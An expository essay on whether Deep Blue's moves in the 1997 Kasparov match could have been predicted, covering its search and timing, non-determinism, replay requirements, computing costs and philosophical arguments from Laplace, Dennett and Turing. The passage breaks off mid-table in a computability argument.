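# Could Deep Blue's Moves Be Predicted with Unlimited Computation? Chess Programs, People and AI Systems Compared

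## The question, and what it means to predict a move

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 in a six-game match in New York in May 1997. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version in Philadelphia the year before, and most experts expected him to win again. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) gives IBM's figure for the new machine's speed as roughly 200 million chess positions a second.

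People often argue that because a chess program like Deep Blue only calculates, and anyone can in principle repeat a calculation, someone with unlimited time could state every move the program will make before it makes it. A human player, they argue, does something besides calculating, often said to be creating new knowledge, and so would stay unpredictable however long the predictor worked. In *Is Chess Predictable?*, Barzangi gives a version of the claim about programs, using an alien with infinite computing power. The alien could run through all of the roughly 10^120 possible games in an instant, so it would find chess perfectly predictable, though no physical computer could do the same.

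Kasparov came to the match with a practical form of this belief. According to BBVA OpenMind, a science site run by a Spanish bank, he expected chess programs to be fast, accurate and predictable. After losing the second game, he cited Deep Blue's unpredictable behaviour as a reason to suspect that IBM's team had interfered. He later wrote that the machine was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is. The comparison fits the inference, since an alarm clock rings at the time it is set for, but it fits his own experience less well, because he had not foreseen what Deep Blue would do.

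### Four questions about one move

Whether a move is predictable depends on who is predicting it, what information they have, when they must make the prediction, and how precise it must be (the exact move, a probability for each legal move, or only the result of the game). Changing any one of these can make a move that was easy to predict hopelessly difficult.

Game 2 of the 1997 match has a good position for seeing this. Deep Blue, playing White, was about to make its 36th move. (Letters name the columns of the board from left to right, numbers the rows from White's side.)

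- White: king g1, queen f2, rooks a1 and a2, bishop c2, pawns a4, b4, c3, d5, f5, g2, h3
- Black: king g8, queen e8, rooks a8 and c8, bishop d6, pawns a6, b5, c4, e5, f6, g7, h6

The two sides have equal forces, and White has 33 legal moves, two of which matter here. The queen can go to b6 (Qb6) and start capturing Black's weak pawns, or the pawn on a4 can take the pawn on b5 (axb5), which opens the left edge of the board for White's rooks. Deep Blue played axb5. Kasparov recaptured, and Deep Blue then moved its bishop to e4 (Be4), which ended Black's one chance of counterplay.

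The grandmasters in the audience and most chess programs of the day favoured the same move, and Deep Blue did not play it. The Independent reported that the grandmasters expected Qb6. *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015) reprints a grandmaster's notes from 1997, which say that most programs, including the commercial ones Fritz and Hiarcs, immediately went for the pawns. Silver thinks Kasparov was counting on this and had offered the pawns as bait.

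Silver then gave the position to the best programs of 2015, and all of them chose axb5. After a little over two minutes, one of them, Komodo 8, produced a main line that correctly predicted Deep Blue's move, Kasparov's recapture and Deep Blue's bishop move. It then predicted that Kasparov would move his queen, but he took a rook. This is a single position, famous because the move was surprising, so it is poor evidence of how often a later program would match Deep Blue. But it shows that the claim "nobody could have predicted that" depends on which predictors are meant.

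Komodo's answer came eighteen years too late to help Kasparov, who was playing against the clock, but it is still useful to someone who only wants to know whether a calculation could reach the move at all. People who call a move predictable "in principle" usually ignore the time limit without saying so.

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) used a chess computer to distinguish three ways of predicting a move. The predictor can follow the program's instructions step by step, which works unless the hardware breaks down. The predictor can trace the machine's physical state through its circuits, which would cover breakdowns too but would take an enormous amount of work. Or the predictor can ignore the insides, work out the most rational move given the aims of chess, and assume that the machine will play it. This third method fails whenever the program has a weakness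 or the predictor is worse at chess than the program. Dennett thought it was nevertheless the only workable method against the best programs of 1971, which had already grown too complex for even their designers to predict by following the code.

The audience in New York had no access to the code or the circuits, so they had to predict moves by judging the position and using what they knew of how computers usually play. ChessBase's *Komodo 8*, a series of articles on the match, points out that IBM later put Deep Blue's logs online. The logs record the machine's analysis as it went along, so someone reading them live would have found its moves far easier to predict than anyone in the hall did.

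Even the position and the program together might not have been enough to predict the move. Schaeffer and Plaat report that Qb6 was available again before the bishop move. Deep Blue first ranked Qb6 highest, but that move's score dropped as the search went on, and the machine chose Be4 after roughly 15 minutes instead of its normal three. A predictor who ran the same calculation but stopped it too soon would have wrongly predicted Qb6.

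What it takes to predict a move also depends on how precise the prediction must be. Suppose that before move 36 a spectator had given Qb6 a 60 per cent chance, axb5 30 per cent, and the other 31 moves 10 per cent between them. Deep Blue's choice of axb5 would not have refuted that forecast. Only a long run of such forecasts would show whether the spectator's percentages were accurate. A spectator who predicted only that White would come out ahead hardly needed to choose between the two moves, since Silver found that Qb6 would also have kept a strong advantage if White followed it with Be4.

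### Deterministic, repeatable, predictable

The inference also conflates three properties, though a program can have one without another. A program is deterministic if its code, starting state and inputs together fix its output. It is repeatable if it gives the same move whenever someone sets up the same position again. It is predictable if some predictor can state the move in advance, and this definition raises all four questions again.

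The ticket machine at a deli counter is deterministic without being repeatable. Press the button and it prints 41; press the same button again and it prints 42. Nothing random has happened. A counter inside has moved on, and the counter is part of the machine's state even though the customer sees only the button. In a chess program, stored results or the time left on the clock can play the counter's part. (The ticket machine is also very easy to predict, so a failure to repeat doesn't imply unpredictability.)

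A result can be repeatable without being predictable. If a tin has a barcode but no price label, the till shows the same price every time, but a shopper can't work out that price from the stripes before the first scan. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a small program that Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, had set up on the Manchester computer. When given a sixteen-figure number, the program replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number they had not tried. The program was deterministic, and Turing could have worked out any reply by hand because he had written it, so whether it was predictable depended on who was trying to predict it.

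A program's move can also be predictable when the program is not deterministic. A reader commenting on McAllester (2005), in *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?*, raised the case of a program that picks at random among the moves it scores equally highly. That program is not deterministic, but any beginner can predict its move in a position with only one legal move. An observer may not be able to tell whether a program is deterministic because, as Turing noted, a machine that uses the digits of pi can look from outside exactly like one that uses dice.

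McAllester argued that a chess program has a choice even though its calculation determines its move, because the rules allow it several moves. In this sense, White had 33 real options at move 36. One can accept or reject this as an account of free will without learning whether a predictor will succeed.

### Laplace's intelligence

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the standard version of the idea that determinism plus enough calculation makes prediction possible, though Leibniz had an earlier one (Information Philosopher, *Laplace's Demon*). *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902), the English translation of an essay that grew out of a 1795 lecture, describes an imaginary intelligence that knows, at one instant, all the forces in nature and the situation of everything in it. If this intelligence were also able to analyse all the data, nothing would be uncertain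 to it, and it would know the future as clearly as the past.

Laplace's intelligence needs the laws of nature, the complete state of the world and the power to calculate. Unlimited time supplies only the last of these. An example that Laplace used for another purpose shows how much this matters. Of three urns A, B and C, one holds only black balls and the other two only white. For someone who knows no more than that, the probability that a ball from C is black is one third. It rises to one half for someone who learns that A is white, and to certainty for someone who learns that B is white as well. The first person cannot get from one third to one half by thinking longer, because that takes information about what is inside an urn.

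Laplace thought determinism applied to people too. He wrote that even the freest will cannot act without a motive that determines it, and he called the contrary opinion an illusion of the mind. He also thought that humans would always remain infinitely far from the intelligence he described. So anyone who uses Laplace's argument to show that Deep Blue is predictable, but says Kasparov is not, needs a separate argument for why Kasparov is different.

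Turing applied the idea to digital computers, writing that it seems always possible to predict a computer's future states from its initial state and inputs. He judged this closer to practicable than Laplace's version. In the physical world, moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. A digital machine jumps between clearly separate states, so disturbances that small die out. But this holds only for errors too small to flip a switch. If a predictor gets one stored digit of a chess program wrong, that error may grow.

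Turing also admitted that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect. He blamed the belief that machines cannot surprise anyone on the false assumption that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it takes in the fact. Someone with a complete copy of Deep Blue's code and state would have everything that determines the next move, but would not know the move without working it out, which unlimited time is supposed to allow.

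### Whose time is unlimited?

The phrase "with unlimited time" leaves open who gets the time, and the two readings lead to different answers.

If the predictor has unlimited computation, Deep Blue still has its usual limits. It searches for three or fifteen minutes and then moves, while the predictor can spend a century working out what that move will be. The predictor has to find the move Deep Blue will actually make, even if it is a mistake. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue searches about 180 billion positions in fifteen minutes. That is a lot to work through by hand, but it is tiny compared with the estimated 10^120 possible games of chess.

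If the player gets the unlimited computing time instead of the predictor, Deep Blue itself could calculate every line to the end of the game before it moves. That would make it a very different player, because it could find out whether a position is a win, a draw or a loss instead of estimating which side is better. The result of the game could then be much easier to predict, but not necessarily the move, since several moves may lead to the same result.

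Barzangi's example of the alien blurs the two readings. By running through every possible game, the alien learns what perfect players could achieve from any position, but not what Deep Blue will play after fifteen minutes. The difference mattered at the end of game 2. Kasparov resigned, and chess players on the Internet soon discovered that he could have forced a draw by checking the white king indefinitely. Schaeffer and Plaat explain that the drawing line ran slightly deeper than Deep Blue's search could reach, and Kasparov had missed it too. An alien that had seen every game to its finish, and assumed that both players had done the same, would have expected Deep Blue not to allow the draw and Kasparov not to resign. It would have been wrong about both because it lacked information about the players, which more chess calculation would not have provided.

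## How Deep Blue chose a move, and why it did not always repeat itself

Predicting Deep Blue's moves, rather than a perfect player's, requires knowing how it chose them. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who designed the machine, describe the process in *Deep Blue* (2001). Deep Blue first looked up the position in a store of opening moves. If it found nothing there, it searched through possible continuations, scored the position at the end of each one, and played the move that led to the best score it could force. Several of these steps used information that could not be obtained from the board alone.

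### Opening moves

The opening book held about 4,000 positions. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin wrote most of it by hand, three other grandmasters helped, and Deep Blue checked every position in overnight runs. While a game stayed in the book, anyone with a copy of the file could have predicted Deep Blue's moves by looking them up.

One of the best-known moves of the match came from this file. Early in game 6, Deep Blue sacrificed a knight, and Kasparov resigned after move 19. According to an audience member's online notes, *Murray Campbell lecture at University of Washington* (brucemo, 1997), the team had put the sacrifice into the book by hand. They didn't expect the position to come up, but they left the move in because Deep Blue gave the resulting position a good score.

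When its opening book had no move for a position, Deep Blue could use a database of 700,000 grandmaster games, which its designers called the extended book. A move that grandmasters had played in the same position received a bonus or a penalty, depending on how often and how recently they had played it, how strong they were and how well they had done. The search then ran as usual, but Deep Blue preferred a move with a bonus of 10 points as long as its score was no more than 10 points below the best alternative. Bonuses could be as large as half a pawn. When one move's bonus was much larger than all the others, Deep Blue could play that move without searching.

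### Searching ahead

Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, explains the search by first imagining a machine powerful enough to follow every line to the end of the game. It would need only three scores, +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It would choose the move with the highest score on its own turns and assume that the opponent would choose the move with the lowest. This method, called minimax, works backwards from the ends of the games until every move the machine could make now has a score.

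Chess is too large for that. A real program stops after a certain number of plies (a ply is one move by one side) and applies an evaluation function, a rule that scores a position without looking further ahead. These scores are estimates, usually in hundredths of a pawn, but the program works backwards from them in the same way.

Deep Blue ran on 30 general-purpose processors, each of which controlled 16 chess chips, 480 in all. In a twelve-ply search, one processor, the master, searched the first four plies. This produced about a thousand positions, which the master divided among itself and the 29 other processors, the workers, to search another four plies. The number of positions grew by another factor of a thousand, and the chips searched the last four plies. The software on the 30 processors handled less than one per cent of the positions but controlled about two thirds of the search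 depth.

Like other chess programs, Deep Blue searched to a shallow depth first, then one ply deeper, and so on, instead of going straight to twelve plies. Each round, or iteration, produced a best move to play if time ran out and a good estimate of which moves to examine first in the next round.

In searches of more than a minute during the 1997 match, Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second. It searched about 100 million a second in positions full of forcing moves and close to IBM's advertised figure of 200 million in quiet ones. Campbell and colleagues estimate that a three-minute search covered every line of play to an average depth of 12.2 plies (the full-width depth).

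Deep Blue searched some lines much more deeply. If White gives check and Black has only one sensible answer, following the pair of moves takes little computation, and a long series of such pairs often decides a game. Deep Blue therefore gave each side separate credit for its forced moves, in steps of a quarter of a ply, with more credit when there were fewer good alternatives. Once a side's credit passed 2, the search went further along that line, by one ply for a credit of 2.5 and by two for 3.25. The other side then lost the same amount of credit, because otherwise the search could have followed a line more or less forever when both sides had forced moves.

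Campbell and colleagues tested this on the position before White's 37th move in game 2, using Deep Blue Jr., a smaller version of the machine with a single general-purpose processor. In the twelfth iteration, the software searched at least eight plies and reached 23 along some lines. They estimate that, with the chips' search included, the deepest lines ran to between 29 and 39 plies. So a predictor who checked every line to only twelve plies could still get the move wrong.

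The chips also searched past the planned depth, looking at captures and certain checks. Without this step, called quiescence search, a program may stop just after its queen takes a pawn and score the position as a pawn ahead, even though its opponent can take the queen on the next move.

### Scoring a position

The chips recognised about 8,000 features of a position, and the evaluation function was essentially the sum of the values of those features. Some features were simple, such as a certain piece on a certain square. Others depended on several facts. For example, a rook is usually worth more on a column that its own pawns don't block. Deep Blue gave a rook about half of this extra value if the pawn in its way could capture an enemy pawn, since the capture might open the column.

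Campbell and colleagues write that this feature was "of critical importance in Game 2", without naming a move. The move list in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* shows where it would have mattered. From move 25, both white rooks stood behind the pawn on a4, which could capture on b5 and did so at move 36 (axb5). A program without this feature would have evaluated the rooks as blocked by the pawn.

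Deep Blue set some of the values it used to score positions only at the start of each search, based on the position then on the board. Deep Blue could therefore give the same future position different scores in searches that began from different positions, so a predictor can't score each position once and reuse that score for the whole game.

Each score had two parts, the ordinary score and a tie-breaker. In a drawn position, the ordinary score was zero, and the tie-breaker held either an evaluation of the position or the number of moves until the position repeated. If every available move led to a theoretical draw, Deep Blue chose the draw in which it rated its own position highest, so predicting its move would require the tie-breaker as well as the ordinary score.

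### A search small enough to do by hand

Suppose White has three possible moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. The program searches two plies ahead and scores the nine positions it reaches. These invented scores are in hundredths of a pawn, and higher is better for White.

| White's move | Black's reply 1 | Black's reply 2 | Black's reply 3 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
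| A | +30 | +50 | +80 | +30 |
| B | +20 | +90 | +60 | +20 |
| C | +60 | +25 | +70 | +25 |

Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so each of White's moves is worth the lowest score in its row. White should play A.

The program can find this out by scoring only six of the nine positions. It scores all three replies to A and finds that A is worth +30. The first reply to B scores +20. Black can therefore hold White to less than A offers, so the program rejects B without scoring the other two replies. The first reply to C scores +60, so the program has to check the second, which scores +25. That rules out C, and the program chooses A.

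This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning. Hsu says it lets a program search roughly twice as deep as plain minimax if the program examines good moves first. In this example, a program that examined the moves in the order B, C, A would have had to score all nine positions.

If the program then looks further ahead with a limit of 180 seconds, it runs out of time before it has finished examining any of the three moves at the new depth, so it plays A. With a limit of 181 seconds, it finds in the extra second that Black's first reply to A is much stronger than it looked and limits White to +10. It also finishes examining B, whose three replies now score +22, +40 and +35. B is therefore worth +22, so the program plays B.

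The position and the program haven't changed, and neither has the rule for choosing a move. Only the time limit has.

### When Deep Blue stopped

Deep Blue set new time limits before each search. The match rules initially gave each player two hours for 40 moves. The machine's normal target was roughly the time it had left divided by the number of moves still to make. At the start of a game this was three minutes, or less once the team's reserve for technical trouble was subtracted. The machine also set a "panic" target of about a third of the time left, which would be 40 minutes at the start.

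At the normal target, Deep Blue usually played the best move it had found so far. It kept searching in three situations:

- The best move's score had fallen by 15 points or more since the last iteration. Deep Blue then went on until it found a move within 15 points of the old score, finished the iteration or reached the panic target.
- The best move from the last iteration seemed to be doing worse than expected, but the search had not yet settled the matter.
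- A different move seemed to be doing better than expected, and the search had not settled that either.

In the last two cases, Deep Blue kept searching until it had an answer or reached the panic target. Campbell and colleagues say these conditions came up often during a game, but that Deep Blue reached the panic target only once in the 1997 match.

In the invented example, a delay of 0.2 seconds can change both the move and the length of the search. Suppose the machine finds at 179.9 seconds that A's score has fallen from +30 to +10, a drop of 20 points. Under Deep Blue's rule, it would search past 180 seconds until it found B at +22, which is within 15 points of A's old score. If the drop appears at 180.1 seconds instead, with no earlier sign of trouble, the machine has already played A.

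### Why the same calculation could take a different course

Deep Blue had more than 500 processors and chips working at once. Its designers describe the parallel search as non-deterministic, because various factors could affect timing and which processor did which job. A single processor that always did the same work in the same order would probably reach a result at nearly the same moment in every run.

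In the example, suppose that after A's score falls, the master sends B to one worker and C to another. B comes out at +22 and C at +18. Both are within 15 points of the old +30, so either is enough to end the search, and the machine plays whichever move is scored first. Deep Blue coordinated its processors far more carefully than this, but its choice could still depend on what it had finished when it stopped.

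Timing could also affect the search through stored results. The software kept a table of positions it had already searched, so that it could reuse the work when a different order of moves led to the same position. Workers passed the results that had taken the most computation up to the master. The table also affected search depth, since a position was supposed to keep the credit it had earned when it appeared earlier. If an entry reached the table slightly sooner, another processor might skip a calculation or follow a line further, and then return a different score.

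The designers call Deep Blue "non-deterministic" because two runs from the same position could do the same kind of work in a different order, so it was not guaranteed to be repeatable. They don't mean that it chose moves at random. Whether it was deterministic depends on what counts as an input. The move could vary if the inputs are only the position and the time on the clock, but there is no obvious way for it to vary if they also include exactly when every message arrived and every chip finished its job.

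Campbell and colleagues don't treat the non-determinism as a major concern, though they complain that it made the system much harder to debug and made the gains from extra chips harder to measure, particularly in positions with many forcing lines. Small differences in timing should rarely change Deep Blue's choice when one move is clearly best. They matter most when two moves have nearly equal scores. Which of those two the machine picks makes little difference to its chances of winning, but it determines whether a prediction of the exact move is correct.

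### What came from earlier moves, and from people

A photograph of the board also leaves out the earlier moves. A player can claim a draw when the same position has occurred three times, so Deep Blue's chips kept a record of the last 32 plies to detect repetitions. Two games can reach the same position by different routes, and a move that repeats an earlier position in one game may lead to a new position in the other. The table of stored results is also hidden, like the ticket machine's counter, but it has millions of entries. If the table is kept from one search to the next, as is common in chess programs, a machine that has played the whole game starts its search with different table contents from a machine that has just been given the position.

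Deep Blue's team set other parts of the machine's state. Before each game, they chose one of several sets of openings, taking into account the match score and how Deep Blue had done with the same colour. They could make last-minute corrections in a small "override" book. The program also raised or lowered the value it gave to draws, depending on the opponent and the match situation.

Hsu confirms that the team changed the evaluation function during the match by altering the values of its features between games. According to brucemo's notes, Campbell said that the changes made after the loss in game 1 went in "before game 3", and brucemo wondered whether this meant that Deep Blue had played the first two games with the same program. Campbell also said that the team later raised the values for king safety a little. So someone with a perfect copy of the game 1 program might have predicted game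 3 wrongly, unless they also knew what the team had changed.

### The last rook move of game 1

A program can also fail to do what its designers wanted. At the end of game 1, Deep Blue was losing with the black pieces. Kasparov pushed a pawn to f6, and Deep Blue moved its rook from d5 to d1, which did nothing to slow Kasparov's pawns. Kasparov then pushed another pawn to g7, and the game was over.

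In his book *Behind Deep Blue*, Hsu blamed a bug for Deep Blue's rook move to d1, which lost instantly. Without the bug, Deep Blue would have played the rook to f5, which would have prolonged the game. The same bug had already made Deep Blue Jr. lose a pawn in a training match against the grandmaster Larry Christiansen. BB+ quotes Hsu's passage in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, a discussion on a computer chess forum.

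The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (2017) gives a different version of what the bug did. It quotes one of the designers as saying that a glitch kept Deep Blue from selecting any of the moves it had analysed, so it made a random move. Kasparov took this move for a sign of deep strategy. In both accounts, the search did not choose the rook move in the normal way, but Hsu describes a fault that the team had met before and doesn't call the move random.

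What a predictor would need depends on which explanation is right. If the bug always turned a particular kind of search result into a particular wrong move, running the exact program would reproduce the rook move to d1 like any other move. If the program picked a legal move at random, the predictor would also need whatever produced the random choice. If the bug only appeared when certain results arrived in a certain order, the predictor would need to know when those results arrived. The bug occurred in two different matches, which makes a one-off hardware failure less likely but doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

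Anyone predicting this move from a correct description of how Deep Blue was supposed to work would have been wrong, as would anyone using Dennett's method of looking for the most rational move. Kasparov seems to have used that method in reverse, seeing the move and then looking for a good reason behind it, when there was none.

### Moves 36 and 37 of game 2

In the next game, Deep Blue played the two moves that Kasparov never got over, axb5 on move 36 and Be4 on move 37. One proposed explanation for axb5 is that Deep Blue was about to play Qb6, found a problem with it, took extra time and switched.

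The closest thing to testimony from the team is *Deep Blue* (Price, 1998), a post to an online discussion group about a presentation by Hsu. Price had asked him whether the machine went into panic mode in game 2. Hsu said it apparently had, since it took so long over the move. Deep Blue had been working on both Qb6 and axb5 throughout, but axb5 only reached the top of the list when the machine rejected Qb6 at the last minute. Hsu did not know why it had rejected Qb6. He had been curious during the game, but the match rules didn't allow him to use the terminal to find out.

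Price calls this move 35, which must be a mistake, because the choice between axb5 and Qb6 came at move 36. A more serious discrepancy is that Schaeffer and Plaat place the long search and the late switch away from Qb6 at move 37. The same thing may have happened twice, or one of the accounts may have the wrong move. The designers' paper doesn't settle which explanation is right. Its statement that Deep Blue went all the way to the panic target only once is consistent with two long searches, since most searches that ran past the normal target ended before the panic target.

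In *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, offers some independent support for the idea that time mattered. When he ran the game through a program, its choice switched back and forth between two moves. He concluded that the moves were close and that the time limit decided between them more than anything else. He doesn't make clear whether he was looking at move 36 or move 37.

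But time can't be the whole explanation, because different programs rank the moves differently. In a test in the Computer Chess Club Archives, the program Shredder ranked axb5 second and Fritz ranked it fourth, whereas all the programs that Silver tried in 2015 chose it. Deep Blue placed a high value on rooks behind a pawn that can capture, which may have helped axb5 compete with Qb6. However, none of these accounts shows that this value was responsible for the final choice.

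The best available explanation for axb5 is therefore that Deep Blue switched to it late, during extra thinking time. This fits the rules of the time control and Hsu's recollection. However, it relies on one listener's report of what Hsu said a year after the match, and Hsu himself was inferring panic mode from the long wait. It also does not explain what the machine had found wrong with Qb6, which is what Kasparov most wanted to know.

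### The dispute over the logs

After the game, Kasparov asked to see printouts of the machine's analysis. *Mind over Machine*, a thesis on the match (Hoekenga, 2007), reports that IBM refused. Benjamin later defended the refusal, arguing that nobody would expect a human player in the middle of a match to reveal every variation he had considered.

Accounts differ on when IBM released the records. Hoekenga says Kasparov got the printouts the day after the match ended. The Conversation says IBM delayed releasing the detailed logs until after it had decommissioned Deep Blue. Both can be right if IBM gave Kasparov some printouts privately and published the full logs later, but neither source says so.

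He complained, according to Hoekenga, that the logs showed which lines the computer had considered but not why it had chosen one of them. Hsu told Price that the logs were fairly basic and that there was no way to record what all the chess processors were doing, so he couldn't have used the logs to find out why Deep Blue rejected Qb6.

Even people who knew computer chess disagreed about how to read the logs. When Price asked Hsu about an interpretation by the chess programmer Amir Ban, Hsu replied that Ban didn't know how to read the output and that it was ridiculous to think Deep Blue had considered axb5 for less than a second. A move's late appearance at the top of the list doesn't show when the machine started working on it. The depth figures were also hard to interpret. Hyatt thought that an entry such as 9(6) meant nine plies in software and six more on the chips, or fifteen before extensions.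 That is much deeper than the average of 12.2 plies that the designers give for a three-minute search.

Setting up the position again and letting Deep Blue search might not have ended the argument. Playing axb5 again would have shown that the machine could find the move without human help, but playing Qb6 would not have proved human interference. Deep Blue rated the two moves so closely that searching in a different order or stopping at a slightly different time might have changed its choice. A fair test would have had to reproduce the conditions of the original search, and the logs did not record them all.

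### What an exact replay would need

The cost of the calculation is a separate problem. Even with unlimited computing power, someone who wanted to be certain of getting Deep Blue's original move by running it again would need:

- the software and the chip design exactly as they were on the day, including their bugs
- the values of all the evaluation features for that game, and the adjustment that made draws look better or worse
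- the opening book, the set of openings that the team had chosen, any last-minute overrides, the summary of grandmaster games and the endgame databases (stored results for positions with few pieces)
- the position on the board, whose turn it was, which special moves such as castling were still legal, and the earlier positions that counted towards a draw by repetition
- the time left on the clock, the number of moves to the next time control and the reserve that the machine was keeping
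- the contents of the table of stored results when the search began, if anything remained from earlier moves
- the number of processors and chips that were working, and how fast each of them ran
- the source of any random choice, if the bug in game 1 really made the machine choose at random
- which processor received each job, when each result came back, and the exact moment at which the search stopped

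## Predicting the program by repeating its calculation

Several items on that list matter only because Deep Blue had hundreds of processors working against a clock. A simpler, idealised Deep Blue would run on one processor, search every line to exactly twelve plies however long that took, and then play the move with the best score. Suppose the predictor has this program's code and its complete state at the start of a move.

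### Running a copy

The predictor can load the code and the state into a second computer and start it. Both machines begin in the same state, and the code allows only one next state, so they are still in the same state after one step. The same is true after every later step, so both machines produce the same move, even if it is a blunder. The predictor doesn't need to understand chess, and the second computer can be slower or of a different make, as long as it carries out the instructions correctly.

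The copy must have the same code and start in the same state. In *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, Hadley imagines a fairground automaton that pours a cup of tea when someone inserts a coin, then either drinks it or leaves it on the table, depending on the positions of its internal wheels. Exact replicas with their wheels in the same positions would all make the same decision. This remains true if the automaton uses a list of random numbers to decide, because every replica has the same list.

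Another of Hadley's automata reads a very fast clock when the coin goes in, and drinks only if the number of nanoseconds has the right parity, odd or even. Its replicas behave alike only if their coins drop at the same nanosecond. Timing also affected the real Deep Blue, though less severely, so a copy would need a record of the original search's timing. It could then process each result in the recorded order, stop at the same point and reach the same move.

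But this record doesn't exist until the search is over, so a predictor who depends on it can only explain the move afterwards. To know the timing in advance, the predictor would have to calculate it from the physical state of the machine, which Dennett thought would take an enormous amount of work. Running the copy 100 times with slightly different timings would take less work. If the copy played axb5 in 97 runs and Qb6 in three, the predictor could forecast axb5 with about 97 per cent confidence, provided that the timings varied in the runs as they do in the real machine.

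### What the calculation costs

At Deep Blue's average speed of 126 million positions a second, a three-minute search covers

126,000,000 × 180 ≈ 2.3 × 10^10 positions,

or about 23 billion. Other figures are higher. Hsu writes that the machine searched close to 40 billion positions for each move, and slides in the Computer Chess Club Archives give a maximum sustained speed of 330 million a second, which would make 59 billion in three minutes.

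A person who checked one position a minute, without sleeping, would need about 43,000 years to check 23 billion positions. A minute per position is optimistic, since Hsu estimates that an ordinary computer needs up to 40,000 instructions to do what a chess chip did for one position. At one instruction a second, a person would need up to 11 hours for each position and up to about 29 million years for the whole search. But eight billion people checking one position a minute each would finish in just under three minutes if they could divide the work perfectly.

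At 40,000 instructions a position, the search takes about 9 × 10^14 instructions. The IBM 704 ran the first complete chess program in 1957. IBM's history of Deep Blue gives the 704's speed as 42,000 instructions a second, so it could have handled about one Deep Blue position a second. For a current desktop computer, the table assumes 16 processor cores (units that can each run a program), each running 10 billion instructions a second. That speed is a round figure for illustration, equal to 4 billion clock cycles a second with 2.5 instructions in each.

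| Computer | Instructions a second | Time to repeat one three-minute search |
|---|---|---|
| IBM 704 | 42,000 | about 680 years |
| One desktop core | 10 billion | about 25 hours |
| Desktop with 16 cores | 160 billion | about 95 minutes |
| 500 such cores | 5 trillion | about 3 minutes |

The estimates in the last two rows are too low in one respect, because they assume that the cores share the work without waiting for one another. They could also be too high, because they use Hsu's upper figure of 40,000 instructions a position. Slides on the chess chip from Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, equate its speed of 2.5 million positions a second with 25 to 100 billion ordinary instructions a second, or 10,000 to 40,000 instructions a position. At 10,000 instructions a position, the 16-core desktop would need about 24 minutes.

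Given Deep Blue's code and state, a home computer could repeat one of its calculations in an evening, although a person could not feasibly do so by hand. Repeating the calculation therefore takes far less than unlimited computation.

### The predictor's deadline

A predictor that takes 95 minutes to calculate a move Deep Blue will play in three minutes can only reconstruct the move after the machine has played it.

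A simulation that finishes after a move has been played can still be evidence of what determined the move. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, imagine a cook, John, who chooses his breakfast each morning from thousands of dishes, depending on his memories and mood. In the evening, scientists scan his flat, body and brain, and lock the data in a safe with a computer that simulates what he'll do. If the computer is fast, they can tell John his choice before he makes it, and if it is slow, they open the safe after breakfast and find the right dish named there. Krumm and Müller argue that whether John chose freely can't depend on the computer's speed. Similarly, if someone had sealed Deep Blue's code and state in a safe before move 36 and the computer inside had produced axb5 a week later, this would be good evidence that the move followed from the code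 and state, although it would have come too late to help Kasparov prepare.

Unlimited calculating time is therefore not enough to predict a move before it is played. The predictor must also calculate faster than the player or start earlier.

A faster machine than Deep Blue was already possible in 1997. Hsu mentions that at least one computer of the same type had over 4,000 general-purpose processors, compared with Deep Blue's 30. He writes that with enough money one could build a chess machine more than a hundred times faster than Deep Blue without faster chips. Such a machine would finish a three-minute search in under two seconds. It would work well for predicting the idealised program's moves, because they depend only on the positions within twelve plies. It would predict the real program's moves less reliably, because spreading the work over thousands more processors would change the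 order in which results arrived.

The predictor can start while Kasparov is still thinking, by preparing Deep Blue's answer to each of his legal moves. If he has 30 legal moves each turn, that takes 30 searches. Preparing for his next move as well takes another 900, and for the one after that another 27,000. Deep Blue's own moves don't multiply the number of searches, because the predictor has already worked them out. For the real machine, the predictor would also have to allow for different clock times and stored results, so the number of searches would grow faster.

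### Finding the move with less work

A predictor needs only the move, so it may be able to skip many of the 23 billion positions, or all of them if only one move is legal.

A less trivial shortcut is to examine the moves in a better order. The program that chose between moves A, B and C in the earlier example scored six positions. If it had looked at Black's second reply to C before the first, it would have scored only five and still chosen A. The order matters far more in a full search. Hsu writes that, with an order close to the best, a program that searches 40 billion positions gets the same result as a plain minimax search up to 40 billion times as large. A predictor who orders the moves better than the idealised Deep Blue can therefore find the same best score by looking at fewer positions. If two moves tie, the predictor also has to know which one the program would keep.

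So exact shortcuts exist. Computer scientists have proved several limits on prediction, but most of these limits apply to methods that must work for every program or for boards of every size.

**The halting problem.** In 1936, Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) applies this to "deciders", programs that either answer a question with yes or no or run forever without answering. He shows that no general method can work out, for every decider and question, whether an answer will come and what it will be. People can keep improving a method so that it is wrong less often, but it must still fail in some cases.

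This is no obstacle to predicting Deep Blue. Its time control forces it to move, so anyone who runs a copy will get an answer. The idealised version has no clock, but it also stops, because there are finitely many positions within twelve plies. Lloyd himself points out that decisions with a time limit are computable if failing to answer by the deadline counts as a no.

**The time hierarchy theorem.** Lloyd's second theorem concerns whether a predictor can find a decider's answer sooner than the decider does, when an answer always comes. He uses the method of Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, who proved in 1965 that computers can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time. Lloyd gives every decider a limit of *T* steps, which depends on the length of its program and of the question, and counts a failure to answer within that limit as a no. He then asks whether one general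 predictor could work out every decider's answer within the same limit.

Suppose it could. Number all the deciders and all the questions, and put the answers in a table. Here is an invented corner of it:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no |
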